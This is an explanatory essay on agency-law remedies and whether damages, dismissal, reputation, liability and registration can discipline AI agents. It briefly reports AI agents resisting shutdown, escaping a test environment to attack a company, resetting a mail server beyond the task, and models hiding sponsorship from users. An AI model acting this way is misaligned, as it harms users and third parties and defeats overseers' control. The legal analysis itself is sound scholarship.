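# Enforcement remedies from agency law and economics, and how far they fit AI agents

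## How damages, dismissal and reputation discipline human agents

An enforcement remedy is a consequence that follows misconduct by someone who acts for another. A stockbroker who cheats a client may have to pay damages, may lose her job, and may find that nobody in the trade will deal with her. Lawyers and economists worked out how such remedies operate by studying human agents, such as brokers, employees, company officers and others who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Companies now sell AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions toward a goal with limited human oversight. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the old remedies fit these systems badly. Assessing that argument requires first understanding how the remedies affect people and why they work when they do.

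### The agency problem and the legal relationship

The usual starting point in economics is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and give the agent some power to decide. If both sides pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will sometimes act against the principal's. This agency problem is hard to solve because the agent usually knows more than the principal. A client cannot easily tell whether a broker recommended a share because it suited the client's savings or because it earned the broker a commission. Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of the problem into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the loss that remains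 despite both.

The law defines agency more narrowly than economics does. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, defines it as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person shows assent to another acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Disloyal Agents* (2007) that a legal agent represents the principal and can create rights and obligations for the principal, whereas the economists' agent may simply provide a service. Economists therefore count garage mechanics and architects as agents, as well as stockbrokers and employees, but lawyers count only the last two. The legal definition also requires a person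 on each side, so calling a piece of software an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in law.

A principal can address the agency problem in advance by designing incentives, such as pay that rises with the principal's profits, and can monitor the agent during the work. Enforcement penalizes the agent after misconduct.

### Three groups of remedies and their three jobs

Kolt sorts the consequences of an agent's misconduct into termination of the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions. How useful each one is depends on whether the aim is to repair the harm (compensation), discourage misconduct by threat (deterrence), or stop the wrongdoer from acting again (disablement). In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) describe similar purposes, but add that courts sometimes punish to express moral judgment.

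Termination is the simplest remedy. The principal revokes the agent's authority to act on its behalf. This disables the agent only in relation to that principal, since a dismissed broker can look for work at another firm. The prospect of dismissal also deters agents who value their position, but dismissal compensates nobody. Contract terms give a disloyal agent little protection. DeMott describes an Iowa case in which a hotel manager's contract promised notice of any breach and a chance to correct it. The court let the owner end the contract anyway, because the manager's series of self-dealing transactions had defeated one of the contract's main purposes.

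Damages compensate the principal, and the threat of them deters misconduct. Courts make damages easier to win when an agent has been disloyal. The principal need only show that the misconduct was a substantial factor in the loss, and does not have to prove that the loss would not have happened otherwise. In serious cases, a court may add punitive damages.

Other penalties do not depend on the principal's loss. A disloyal agent must hand over any profit from the breach, even if the principal gained from it. In an illustration DeMott takes from the Restatement, an owner pays a jockey $500 to ride her horse, and a gambler secretly promises him another $5,000 if the horse wins, which it does. The jockey has breached his duty of loyalty even though everyone wanted the horse to win, because the side payment may have influenced how he followed the owner's instructions. The owner might, for example,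 have wanted him to spare the horse for later races.

Courts can go further and take back the agent's pay. In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth*, a banker secretly accepted investment opportunities from three clients over a year and a half, while serving his employer loyally on a fourth deal. The court made him give up the profits and held that the bank could also reclaim everything it had paid him in that period. He objected that his deals had made money for the bank overall. Some courts accept this kind of argument and reduce the forfeiture. DeMott thinks they are wrong to, because an agent who expects to keep his pay whenever the principal can't prove harm will be tempted to be disloyal and gamble that it can't. In *Kaye v. Rosefielde* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court likewise allowed an employer that had lost nothing to recover a disloyal employee's salary, but only for the period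 of disloyalty. Judges have considerable discretion. In one case, a bank employee who pleaded guilty to fraud had received about half a million dollars in pay and benefits over nine years. The court took back only his bonuses, $22,360, noting that he had already been ordered to repay what he had stolen.

Forfeiture of this kind is mainly a deterrent. Loss of a licence also deters, and it prevents further misconduct more thoroughly than dismissal because it shuts the agent out of the whole trade, as prison does by force.

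Informal sanctions, the last of Kolt's groups, don't require a court. Clients leave, colleagues talk, and the agent carries a lasting stigma. These sanctions deter misconduct, and they disable the agent to the extent that people who have heard about the misconduct stay away, but they don't compensate the victim.

### When misconduct does not pay

The deterrent side of all this fits into one line. For an agent who cares only about expected money, misconduct does not pay when

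p × (D + W + R) > G

Here p is the chance of being caught, D the damages a court could collect, W the value of the job lost, R the value of the reputation lost, and G the gain from the misconduct.

This framework comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), which treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. With a gain of Y, a punishment equivalent to f in money and a probability p of conviction, the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). If each dollar is worth the same to the offender, this simplifies to Y − pf, so the offender expects a net loss once pf exceeds Y. The line above states the same condition, with the punishment split into its parts.

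Suppose a broker can gain $10,000 by cheating a client, and the firm or the client would catch her one time in four. Damages of $50,000 would cost her $12,500 on average, which is more than the gain and so deters her. If she only had to hand back the profit when caught, she would still gain $7,500 on average. A rule that only strips gains therefore leaves cheating attractive unless detection is certain.

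People may not weigh the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty equally. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to a higher chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of people who like risk. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s that compared seven serious felonies across American states and found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Burglars and car thieves may respond differently from stockbrokers, so this is thin evidence about human agents in general, but it gives some reason not to rely on severity alone.

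Agency law tries to raise the probability of detection, p, directly by requiring agents to report their own misconduct. In *Item Software v. Fassihi*, a sales director tried to lure away his employer's main supplier for a company of his own. The English Court of Appeal held that his silence about this was a separate breach of loyalty. It reasoned that enforcement would otherwise depend on the employer's luck in finding out. An older English decision, *Bell v. Lever Brothers*, had refused to impose a duty to confess on employees. Agents who cheat may not confess even when required to, but the duty still gives the principal a further claim once the truth emerges.

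### The judgment-proof problem

Now suppose the broker has only $20,000 that a court could take. Even if the court awards $50,000, her expected cost is a quarter of $20,000, or $5,000, so cheating is profitable again. Raising the award to $500,000 would not increase that expected cost. To deter her with damages alone, the firm or the client would have to catch her more than half the time.

A wrongdoer with too few assets to pay what a court would award is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Under a rule that makes people pay for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care in the model, and care then rises with wealth. A negligence rule does somewhat better because people who take proper care owe nothing,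 which gives even many who could not pay in full a reason to be careful. The model covers carelessness, not fraud, but in either case a person can pay no more in damages than they own.

That ceiling also limits how much a lawmaker can save by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Detection costs money, while raising a fine costs very little. In theory, a $125,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being caught deters a broker as well as a $50,000 fine with a one-in-four chance, because the expected fine is $12,500 in both cases. But the larger fine deters as well only if the broker has $125,000 to pay it.

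Insurance only partly solves this problem. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover, 70% of the premium goes toward the $70,000 he would never have paid anyway, so he may reasonably buy none. The law can require people to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve people's decisions about risk but also shut some poorer people out of the activity. Much depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because insurance weakens the incentive to take care when they can't.

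The alternative is to hold someone with money liable. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee, though in most American states it doesn't apply when the employee acted purely for private ends. Agency law still imposes liability in some of those cases. A brokerage firm that acts for a client must answer to the client for an individual broker's disloyalty. DeMott gives practical reasons. The firm is easier to find and has more money to pay with, and the prospect of paying makes it choose and supervise its people more carefully.

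Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. A principal hires an agent to prevent an accident that would hurt outsiders, and a regulator divides a fine between the two. If the principal had to make sure that the agent could pay, the division would not matter, because the pair would adjust their private contract to offset it. Without that guarantee, every increase in the agent's share weakens prevention, because part of the fine falls on someone who cannot pay it and the pair together face a smaller penalty. A regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should then fine the principal alone. If the agent holds most of the bargaining power, however, this rule can produce more precaution than is worth its cost, and the total expected fine has to be lowered. Firms seem to understand that they can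 reduce liability by shifting it to a party who cannot pay. Pommey cites earlier empirical work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that large companies left hazardous production to small firms with few assets.

### What a job and a good name add

Dismissal can deter an agent who has no money to pay damages. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, gave the standard account of how this works. An employer who cannot watch everyone all the time pays more than the going rate and fires those it catches shirking. The threat of dismissal deters shirking because a dismissed worker loses the extra pay and may spend time unemployed. It would not deter a worker who could immediately find an equally good job. Similarly, in Becker's model, better legal earnings make crime less attractive.

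Suppose the broker with $20,000 also has a job worth $30,000 more to her than the next best one, counting all the years she expects to keep it. A one-in-four chance of losing the job is an expected loss of $7,500. Adding the $5,000 in expected damages brings the total to $12,500, which is now enough to deter her.

Reputation can discipline agents in a similar way without an employer. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered firms whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. Customers pay a price above cost, and they leave once they learn that a firm has cheated them. The firm stays honest as long as the profit it expects from future sales exceeds what it would gain by passing off bad goods as good once. A broker with loyal clients is in much the same position. The formula is a little crude here because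 it uses one p throughout. Clients can leave on a suspicion that would not be enough proof for a court, so misconduct may lead to lost business more often than to damages.

All three remedies require a wrongdoer who can be identified, because p multiplies every term. If nobody can tell who did it, the wrongdoer's assets and career make no difference. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* therefore separates the wrongdoer who escapes detection from the one who cannot pay, two cases that earlier writers had treated as one. Damages also require the wrongdoer to have assets. Dismissal and lost reputation deter only someone with a future worth protecting, so they have little effect on a broker who means to retire next month.

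Deterrence also requires an agent who weighs the threat of a penalty. The agent need not calculate well (Becker expressly does not assume perfect knowledge), but must dislike the penalty and act on that dislike. Lemley and Casey observe that courts can count on most people not wanting to go to jail. Compensation and incapacitation do not require the agent to respond to a threat. Damages make up a client's loss even if the person who pays them never feared having to, and a broker who loses her licence can no longer practise even if she never thought about losing it.

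## Kolt's case for holding people and firms liable instead

Kolt says these remedies are "very difficult" to apply to AI agents, and gives a different reason for each group of remedies. Some reasons concern what an AI agent owns, and others concern what it responds to.

### Termination, penalties and reputation

Kolt sees two obstacles to terminating an AI agent, though termination looks like the easiest remedy to carry over because a user can cancel the agent's passwords and permissions in minutes. Switching the agent off may be too disruptive if it does high-stakes work, and a capable agent may resist. The first obstacle also arises with human agents. A bank may keep a difficult trader because nobody else understands his positions, and a bank that runs its payments through an AI agent faces a similar problem. Resistance is more unusual, because a firm that fires a broker can normally rely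 on its own computers to lock her out.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful about controlling AI agents through software. They argue that modern software engineering, particularly client-server architecture, addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. In a client-server system, one program sends requests and another, usually on a separate machine, checks and fulfils them, so a bank's server can reject a transfer no matter what the AI agent does. But these checks only prevent misconduct beforehand, and they depend on the firm that runs the server, which is a reason to hold that firm liable when it leaves them out.

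Kolt writes that AI agents do not, by default, explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison would punish or deter them. Loss of reputation would not affect a system that is insensitive to it either. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026) that AI agents have "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake".

An AI agent that has no assets poses a different problem from one that doesn't respond to losing them. An agent that can't pay is like the judgment-proof broker, and the usual remedies apply. Someone else can be held liable for it, or its owner can buy insurance or set money aside. If the owner puts $1 million in an account to cover any harm the agent does, its victims can collect. But the account won't deter the agent if losing the money makes no difference to how it behaves, because the deterrence condition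 applies only to an agent that weighs losses against gains. Conversely, an AI agent trained to conserve a budget might respond to a threatened fine even though it legally owns nothing.

Kolt takes this part of the argument from Lemley and Casey, who reason that a penalty deters a robot (they use the word for software too) only if it is part of the objective the robot optimises. A day-trading program already has an objective measured in money, so its designers could include an expected fine as a cost. A fine of any size won't deter a parole program that minimises reoffending unless somebody converts dollars into its measure of reoffending.

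Machines that learn complicate this, and many AI agents now run on language models, whose developers train tendencies into them without specifying a single quantity to maximise. Lemley and Casey open with a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge, because being carried back reliably brought it closer to the centre. The engineers had meant only to interrupt the drone, but they had rewarded it for leaving. A court that imposes a fine has even less control over what a system learns from it.

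Kolt credits the legal scholar Lawrence Solum with the objection that corporations, like AI agents, don't value personal freedom. Courts discipline corporations partly through the people who own and run them. Developers could instead build AI agents that care about money or survival, but Kolt thinks this would backfire and prefers to hold people and firms liable.

### Incompetent agents and skilled ones

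Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault in an AI agent. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a bad motive, but an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence. A bonus or fine would not make the agent more competent.

There is plenty of evidence that AI agents can be incompetent. Cheong and colleagues describe a case from Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which an agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. They also cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who tested 14 leading agents and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not made the agents reliable. An agent that could solve a task often failed when it tried the task again.

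Skilled agents have caused harm as well. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 700 AI agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. It is hard to blame this on incompetence, but it doesn't look much like a broker's secret commission either, since an AI agent can skilfully pursue an assigned goal by means its developer never allowed. Kolt's distinction still holds for everyday errors, but it fits the agents of late 2026 less well than the early ones the article discusses, such as AutoGPT and OpenAI's Operator.

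Even for errors, the distinction leaves some remedies available. Employers dismiss or retrain incompetent clerks, and neither step depends on the clerk's motives. Shavell's model of accidents also deals with carelessness, and in it the threat of damages encourages whoever can take more care to do so. With an AI agent, that may be the company that tests it or the user who checks its work.

### Who should pay

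Kolt argues that liability should compensate victims and make the people behind AI agents more careful. Developers, deployers and users could all be held liable. Choosing among them raises the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that each can blame another. If courts looked for the most culpable party, companies might try to avoid blame by citing the AI agent's autonomy.

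Ordinary agency rules could make this worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a company could escape liability by failing to control the AI agent it operates, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent's behaviour.

Kolt would instead allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. That means asking who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the skill and money to act. Suppose a small online shop uses an AI agent built on a large laboratory's model, and the agent emails customers' bank details to a stranger. The laboratory knew from its tests that the model was easy to trick, and could have trained it further. The shop could easily have kept the bank details out of the agent's reach. The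 shop may well have been better placed to prevent the harm, but if it has $50,000 and the customers have lost $2 million, only the laboratory can pay for the loss. Kolt doesn't say how to weigh the two considerations when they point to different parties. Pommey's model gives some support for holding the party with money liable, because a solvent firm can use its contracts to press for precautions. In that model, however, the solvent party hires the other, whereas here the laboratory sells to the shop.

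Kolt borrows from the Restatement to decide when liability should arise. Section 7.04 makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongs that the principal authorised or later ratified, which would cover some users. Section 7.05 adds liability for the principal's own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the agent. A comparable rule would cover a developer that trained a model carelessly, or a deployer that kept one in service after repeated failures. It would also weaken Oliver's objection, because failing to supervise would itself be the wrong.

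Kolt admits that the unpredictability of AI agents weakens this argument, because negligence under section 7.05 requires a foreseeable likelihood of harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes the risk. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the shop's agent would write to that particular stranger, but anyone could foresee that an agent with access to bank details might leak them.

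The standard of care is another problem. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so by analogy courts would hold an AI agent adapted for medicine, say, to a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same work. Kolt worries that wealthy developers such as OpenAI and Google would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to poorer companies, whose products might be less safe. Those companies would also be closer to judgment-proof. Cheong and colleagues add that courts have no ordinary standard to start from. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes establish what counts as a competent lawyer, whereas a benchmark score only shows what a model can do under test conditions.

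Holding people and firms liable depends on evidence, so Kolt also proposes measures to make AI agents' activity visible. Identifiers would show that an agent took part in an activity, logs would record what it did, and real-time surveillance would track it as it worked. Outside auditors would get more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. These measures should raise the chance of detection. AI agents have an advantage over brokers here, because developers can make them produce detailed records automatically and can read the intermediate reasoning they write out. Kolt cautions, however, that this text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

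Making a firm pay changes an AI agent's behaviour only indirectly, and Lemley and Casey describe several ways the effect can be lost. A company that expects someone else to pay has little reason to respond. Programmers may see no reason to think about the law, or may resent the legal department's interference. Commercial pressure can outweigh legal costs: people might not buy a self-driving car that would kill its driver to spare a pedestrian, whatever the courts would prefer. And a company that follows economists' advice and writes a price for injuries into its software may turn a jury against it. Liability can still influence a firm, however, because a firm has money and customers to lose.

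### Tools, shadow principals and supply chains

DeMott has since objected to calling AI systems "agents" at all. DeMott's *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), describes such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. As a tool, it lacks the legal capacity that an agent needs. DeMott warns that selective borrowing separates the terms of agency law from the rules that give them meaning. One of those rules treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows, so if software counted as an agent, a company might be treated as knowing whatever its software had processed.

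Kolt has an answer to this. Kolt disclaims any direct application of agency law to AI agents in a footnote, and uses Section 7.05 only as a model for a new rule. Treating AI agents as tools also leads to many of the same defendants, because people can be liable for using a tool carelessly or for making a defective one. Mik raises harder questions in a 2025 Jotwell review of Kolt, asking when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Kolt leaves these largely unexplored, but a court could apply Kolt's tests of prevention and resources without settling them.

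DeMott would keep one part of agency law, the doctrine of apparent authority. Where a company presents an AI agent to customers as acting for it, the doctrine could help make the company liable even if the agent departed from its instructions. Mik doubts that customers see the company and the AI agent as two separate parties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. That approach makes the company responsible for the chatbot without relying on agency law.

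Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, thinks agency law is worth adapting but finds that it does not properly account for developers. Lee calls them shadow principals because they exert persistent and largely hidden influence over an AI agent while it purportedly acts for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also apply the term to platform providers and advertisers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that a developer configures to favour shops that share revenue, using instructions the user never sees. Models do follow such instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

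Kolt's proposal already includes developers, who are probably best able to prevent this kind of harm. But each user loses little, so few will sue. If a hidden preference costs each of ten million shoppers $3, the developer and its partners will keep most of the $30 million. Agency law requires a disloyal agent to hand over its profits, but courts could apply that remedy to a developer only if they first decided that the developer owed the user loyalty. Lee's argument is most useful here, because Kolt's two tests cover preventing and repairing harm, not who should keep the gains.

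Cheong and colleagues doubt that a victim can identify the right firm. Data vendors, model trainers, hosts and application developers all shape an AI agent, and it is rarely clear which of them caused the harm. Without internal logs, the same bad output could reflect inadequate testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. They don't think vicarious liability solves this problem. It covers only wrongs within the scope of employment, which courts determine partly by looking at human failings such as drunkenness. Being drunk during working hours can fall within a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for software.

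However, their own suggestions are close to Kolt's position. They favour strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defined categories of harm, and presumptions against defendants who control the evidence. They also accept that whoever is best placed to manage the risk should be liable. Lemley and Casey expected courts to resolve disputes between suppliers eventually, as they have long done for other products, but cautioned that when a system learns by itself, we may never know who was to blame.

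### The law in December 2026

California has partly closed the loophole that worried Oliver. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which legislators passed as Assembly Bill 316, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the state's labour federation and opposition from its chamber of commerce. But defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can argue that nobody could have expected what the AI did.

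The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, changes what victims have to prove. Cheong and colleagues cite it as an example of combining strict liability for defects with presumptions that make up for the victim's lack of information. This approach partly addresses Cheong and colleagues' own worry about causation.

In the United States as a whole, the law is unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, and he argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubt that current law is enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show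 when an AI agent acted on its own, and it is unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it would be to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

The intent requirement is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a negligence claim doesn't need intent. A company that carelessly deployed an AI agent could still have to pay for foreseeable damage. The case is harder when the company took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway, and proposals in Congress differ on this point. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible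 even if they had taken reasonable care. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, comes closer to Kolt's concern with resources, because it would let a deployer seek dismissal of a claim if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, wrote on 2 December that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of models.

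Even strict liability requires a defendant. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that older non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. For these agents, Kolt's identifiers would help only if they led to a person or firm that a court could reach.

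## Proposals to sanction or suspend the AI agent itself

Making people and firms pay achieves little when nobody can find them, or when they took reasonable care and the AI agent did damage anyway. Some writers therefore propose sanctioning or suspending the agent as well. One approach gives the agent property that a court can take, in the hope that the threat of losing it will deter misconduct. The other registers agents, keeps a human answerable for each, and suspends those that cause harm, which doesn't rely on deterring the agent.

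### Why human liability might not be enough

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) asks readers to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company would deserve punishment if a manager had ordered the violence or hired carelessly. Usually, though, the company can't know an employee's intentions or watch every move, while the employee knows the plan and can simply abandon it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that people who build and use AI agents are often in the same position as Wal-Mart. Training gives a model goals that its developer didn't exactly choose, and users delegate decisions so that they don't have to check each one.

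The analogy fits users better than developers because users don't make the model, just as Wal-Mart didn't make its employee. A developer can test a model thousands of times before release and retrain it afterwards, though even a careful developer will miss some faults.

To penalise an AI agent, a court has to know which one is responsible. In the article's main example, a household asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that authorised the connection.

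Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links an act to the human behind it, much as banking rules link a payment to a known customer. Thick identity picks out the AI actor that did it, a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals. Holding humans liable requires only thin identity, but deterring the AI agent also requires thick identity, because the penalty has to fall on whatever made the decision. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them gets them, Anna can take the punishment while Betty carries on, so a court has to treat them as one. Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins, and their developer may not know which.

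### How an A-corp works

One proposal is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. Its owners must put their names on a public record. Like any company, an A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The A-corp's owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code for making digital signatures that others can check but can't forge. The manager can then issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the signature against a public registry before dealing with any of them. An act legally belongs to the A-corp only if the signature is valid, and the A-corp then cannot argue that a rogue copy exceeded its orders. An investigator can solve the problem of thin identity by tracing the token back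 to the key, the company and the human owner.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone inspecting the software's goals. If a manager gives broad powers to an AI system with different goals, the system may spend the company's money on those goals, and the manager has no legal way to recover it. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. Managers that choose badly run out of money and their companies fail, so the surviving A-corps should tend to behave like single agents.

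The threat of damages is meant to work because an AI agent needs resources to reach any goal, which the paper calls the resource constraint thesis. Above all, it needs computing power, because software can't run without a computer. If an A-corp that manages a warehouse has to pay a $40,000 judgment, it has $40,000 less for stock and processing time. A system that plans ahead will try to avoid that, whether or not it feels anything. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, makes a similar argument for letting AI agents run companies. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he thinks the prospect of bankruptcy or forced dissolution would give such a company reason to behave.

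This is a good answer to Kolt's point that AI agents don't value money by default, since an agent can need money without valuing it for its own sake. But the threat works only if the agent's goals outlast the lawsuit. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight this afternoon will have finished long before a court takes anything, like the broker who plans to retire next month.

A fine may also fail to deter the AI managers if the human owner withdraws the profits every month, because it takes money they would never have used. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the money out of the company and wind it down. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead pay their AI managers a sort of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. Deterrence would then depend on owners choosing to fund goals they don't share.

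### A fund that compensates without deterring

A fund can be useful even if it never changes the agent's behaviour. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its software.

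A "digital peculium" would set aside a capped sum to pay claims arising from an AI agent's dealings. The name comes from Roman law, under which a slave couldn't own property, but a master could let him manage a fund called the peculium. People who traded with the slave could generally recover from the master up to the fund's value.

Suppose a company sets aside a $100,000 fund for its purchasing agent, and the balance doesn't affect how the agent behaves. In one year the agent misleads three suppliers, who lose $20,000 each. The fund compensates them in full, paying out $60,000, but the agent will mislead suppliers just as often the next year. If the company has to refill the fund, the payments deter the company, which has a reason to spend up to $60,000 a year on fixing the agent. If the agent has no owner, nobody refills the fund, and at that rate the money runs out before the end of the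 second year. Because the fund is capped, a fourth supplier who lost $70,000 in the first year would receive only the remaining $40,000.

Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* takes a similar view of what such funds can do. Predicting whether money would deter an AI agent requires guessing how it makes decisions, but anyone can check whether an account holds enough to pay a claim and whether a court can reach it. However, money can't undo some harms, such as the loss of privacy when an agent publishes a client's psychiatric records.

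### Registration and suspension

Rajagopalan rejects personhood for AI agents and starts from the problem that some agents have no identifiable human behind them. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, from negligence to strict liability, and finds that all five fail for the third group.

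The alternative is a set of six layers borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers, none of which requires the agent to fear punishment. In a rough example, a delivery firm has an AI agent that buys fuel. Registration would record the firm as answerable for the agent. Identification would require the agent to present its registered number whenever it acted, and verification would let the fuel supplier check that number. Under financial responsibility, the firm would have to show that it could pay for harm the agent might do, with more backing for an agent that had wider powers. Lifecycle traceability would keep a record of the agent as the firm updated, copied or retired it. Suspension would stop the agent from operating.

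*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent and gives deployers legal protections in return. According to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the description covers the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. Full registration also requires a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum) and an agreed way of resolving disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use the registry to price risk, and hopes that cheaper insurance will attract more registrations without a government mandate.

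The server checks that Desai and Riedl describe could make suspension work better on AI agents than on people. A broker who has lost her licence can keep taking clients' money until somebody notices, but a bank's server that consults a registry can refuse a suspended agent's next transfer. Desai and Riedl would use these checks to supplement liability, leaving legal responsibility with people and firms. *Law at the Speed of AI* would build the law into the checks by testing each governed action, before the agent takes it, against the legal documents that define the agent's authority. A check can enforce only the rules somebody has written into it. A server can easily block a $5 million transfer, but it will probably let through an ordinary $500 order that the agent obtained by lying.

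The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. A-corps also need a registry, which can revoke a key. Pearson quotes Rajagopalan as accepting that a corporate shell could provide the same guarantees, as long as a human or a human-owned entity answers for the harm. The two sides still disagree about whether the agent's own money can influence its behavior and how far the owner's liability should be limited.

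### Conflicts of interest and resistance to shutdown

Agency law tries to keep agents, like the jockey in DeMott's illustration, from having a private stake in the work they do for others. Kolt takes up Oliver's objection that an AI agent with its own money to protect would have this kind of conflict of interest. Suppose an AI agent is choosing between two suppliers for a customer, and one offers the agent's A-corp a $200 fee. If more money means more computing power for the agent, it has a reason to choose that supplier even if the other is better for the customer.

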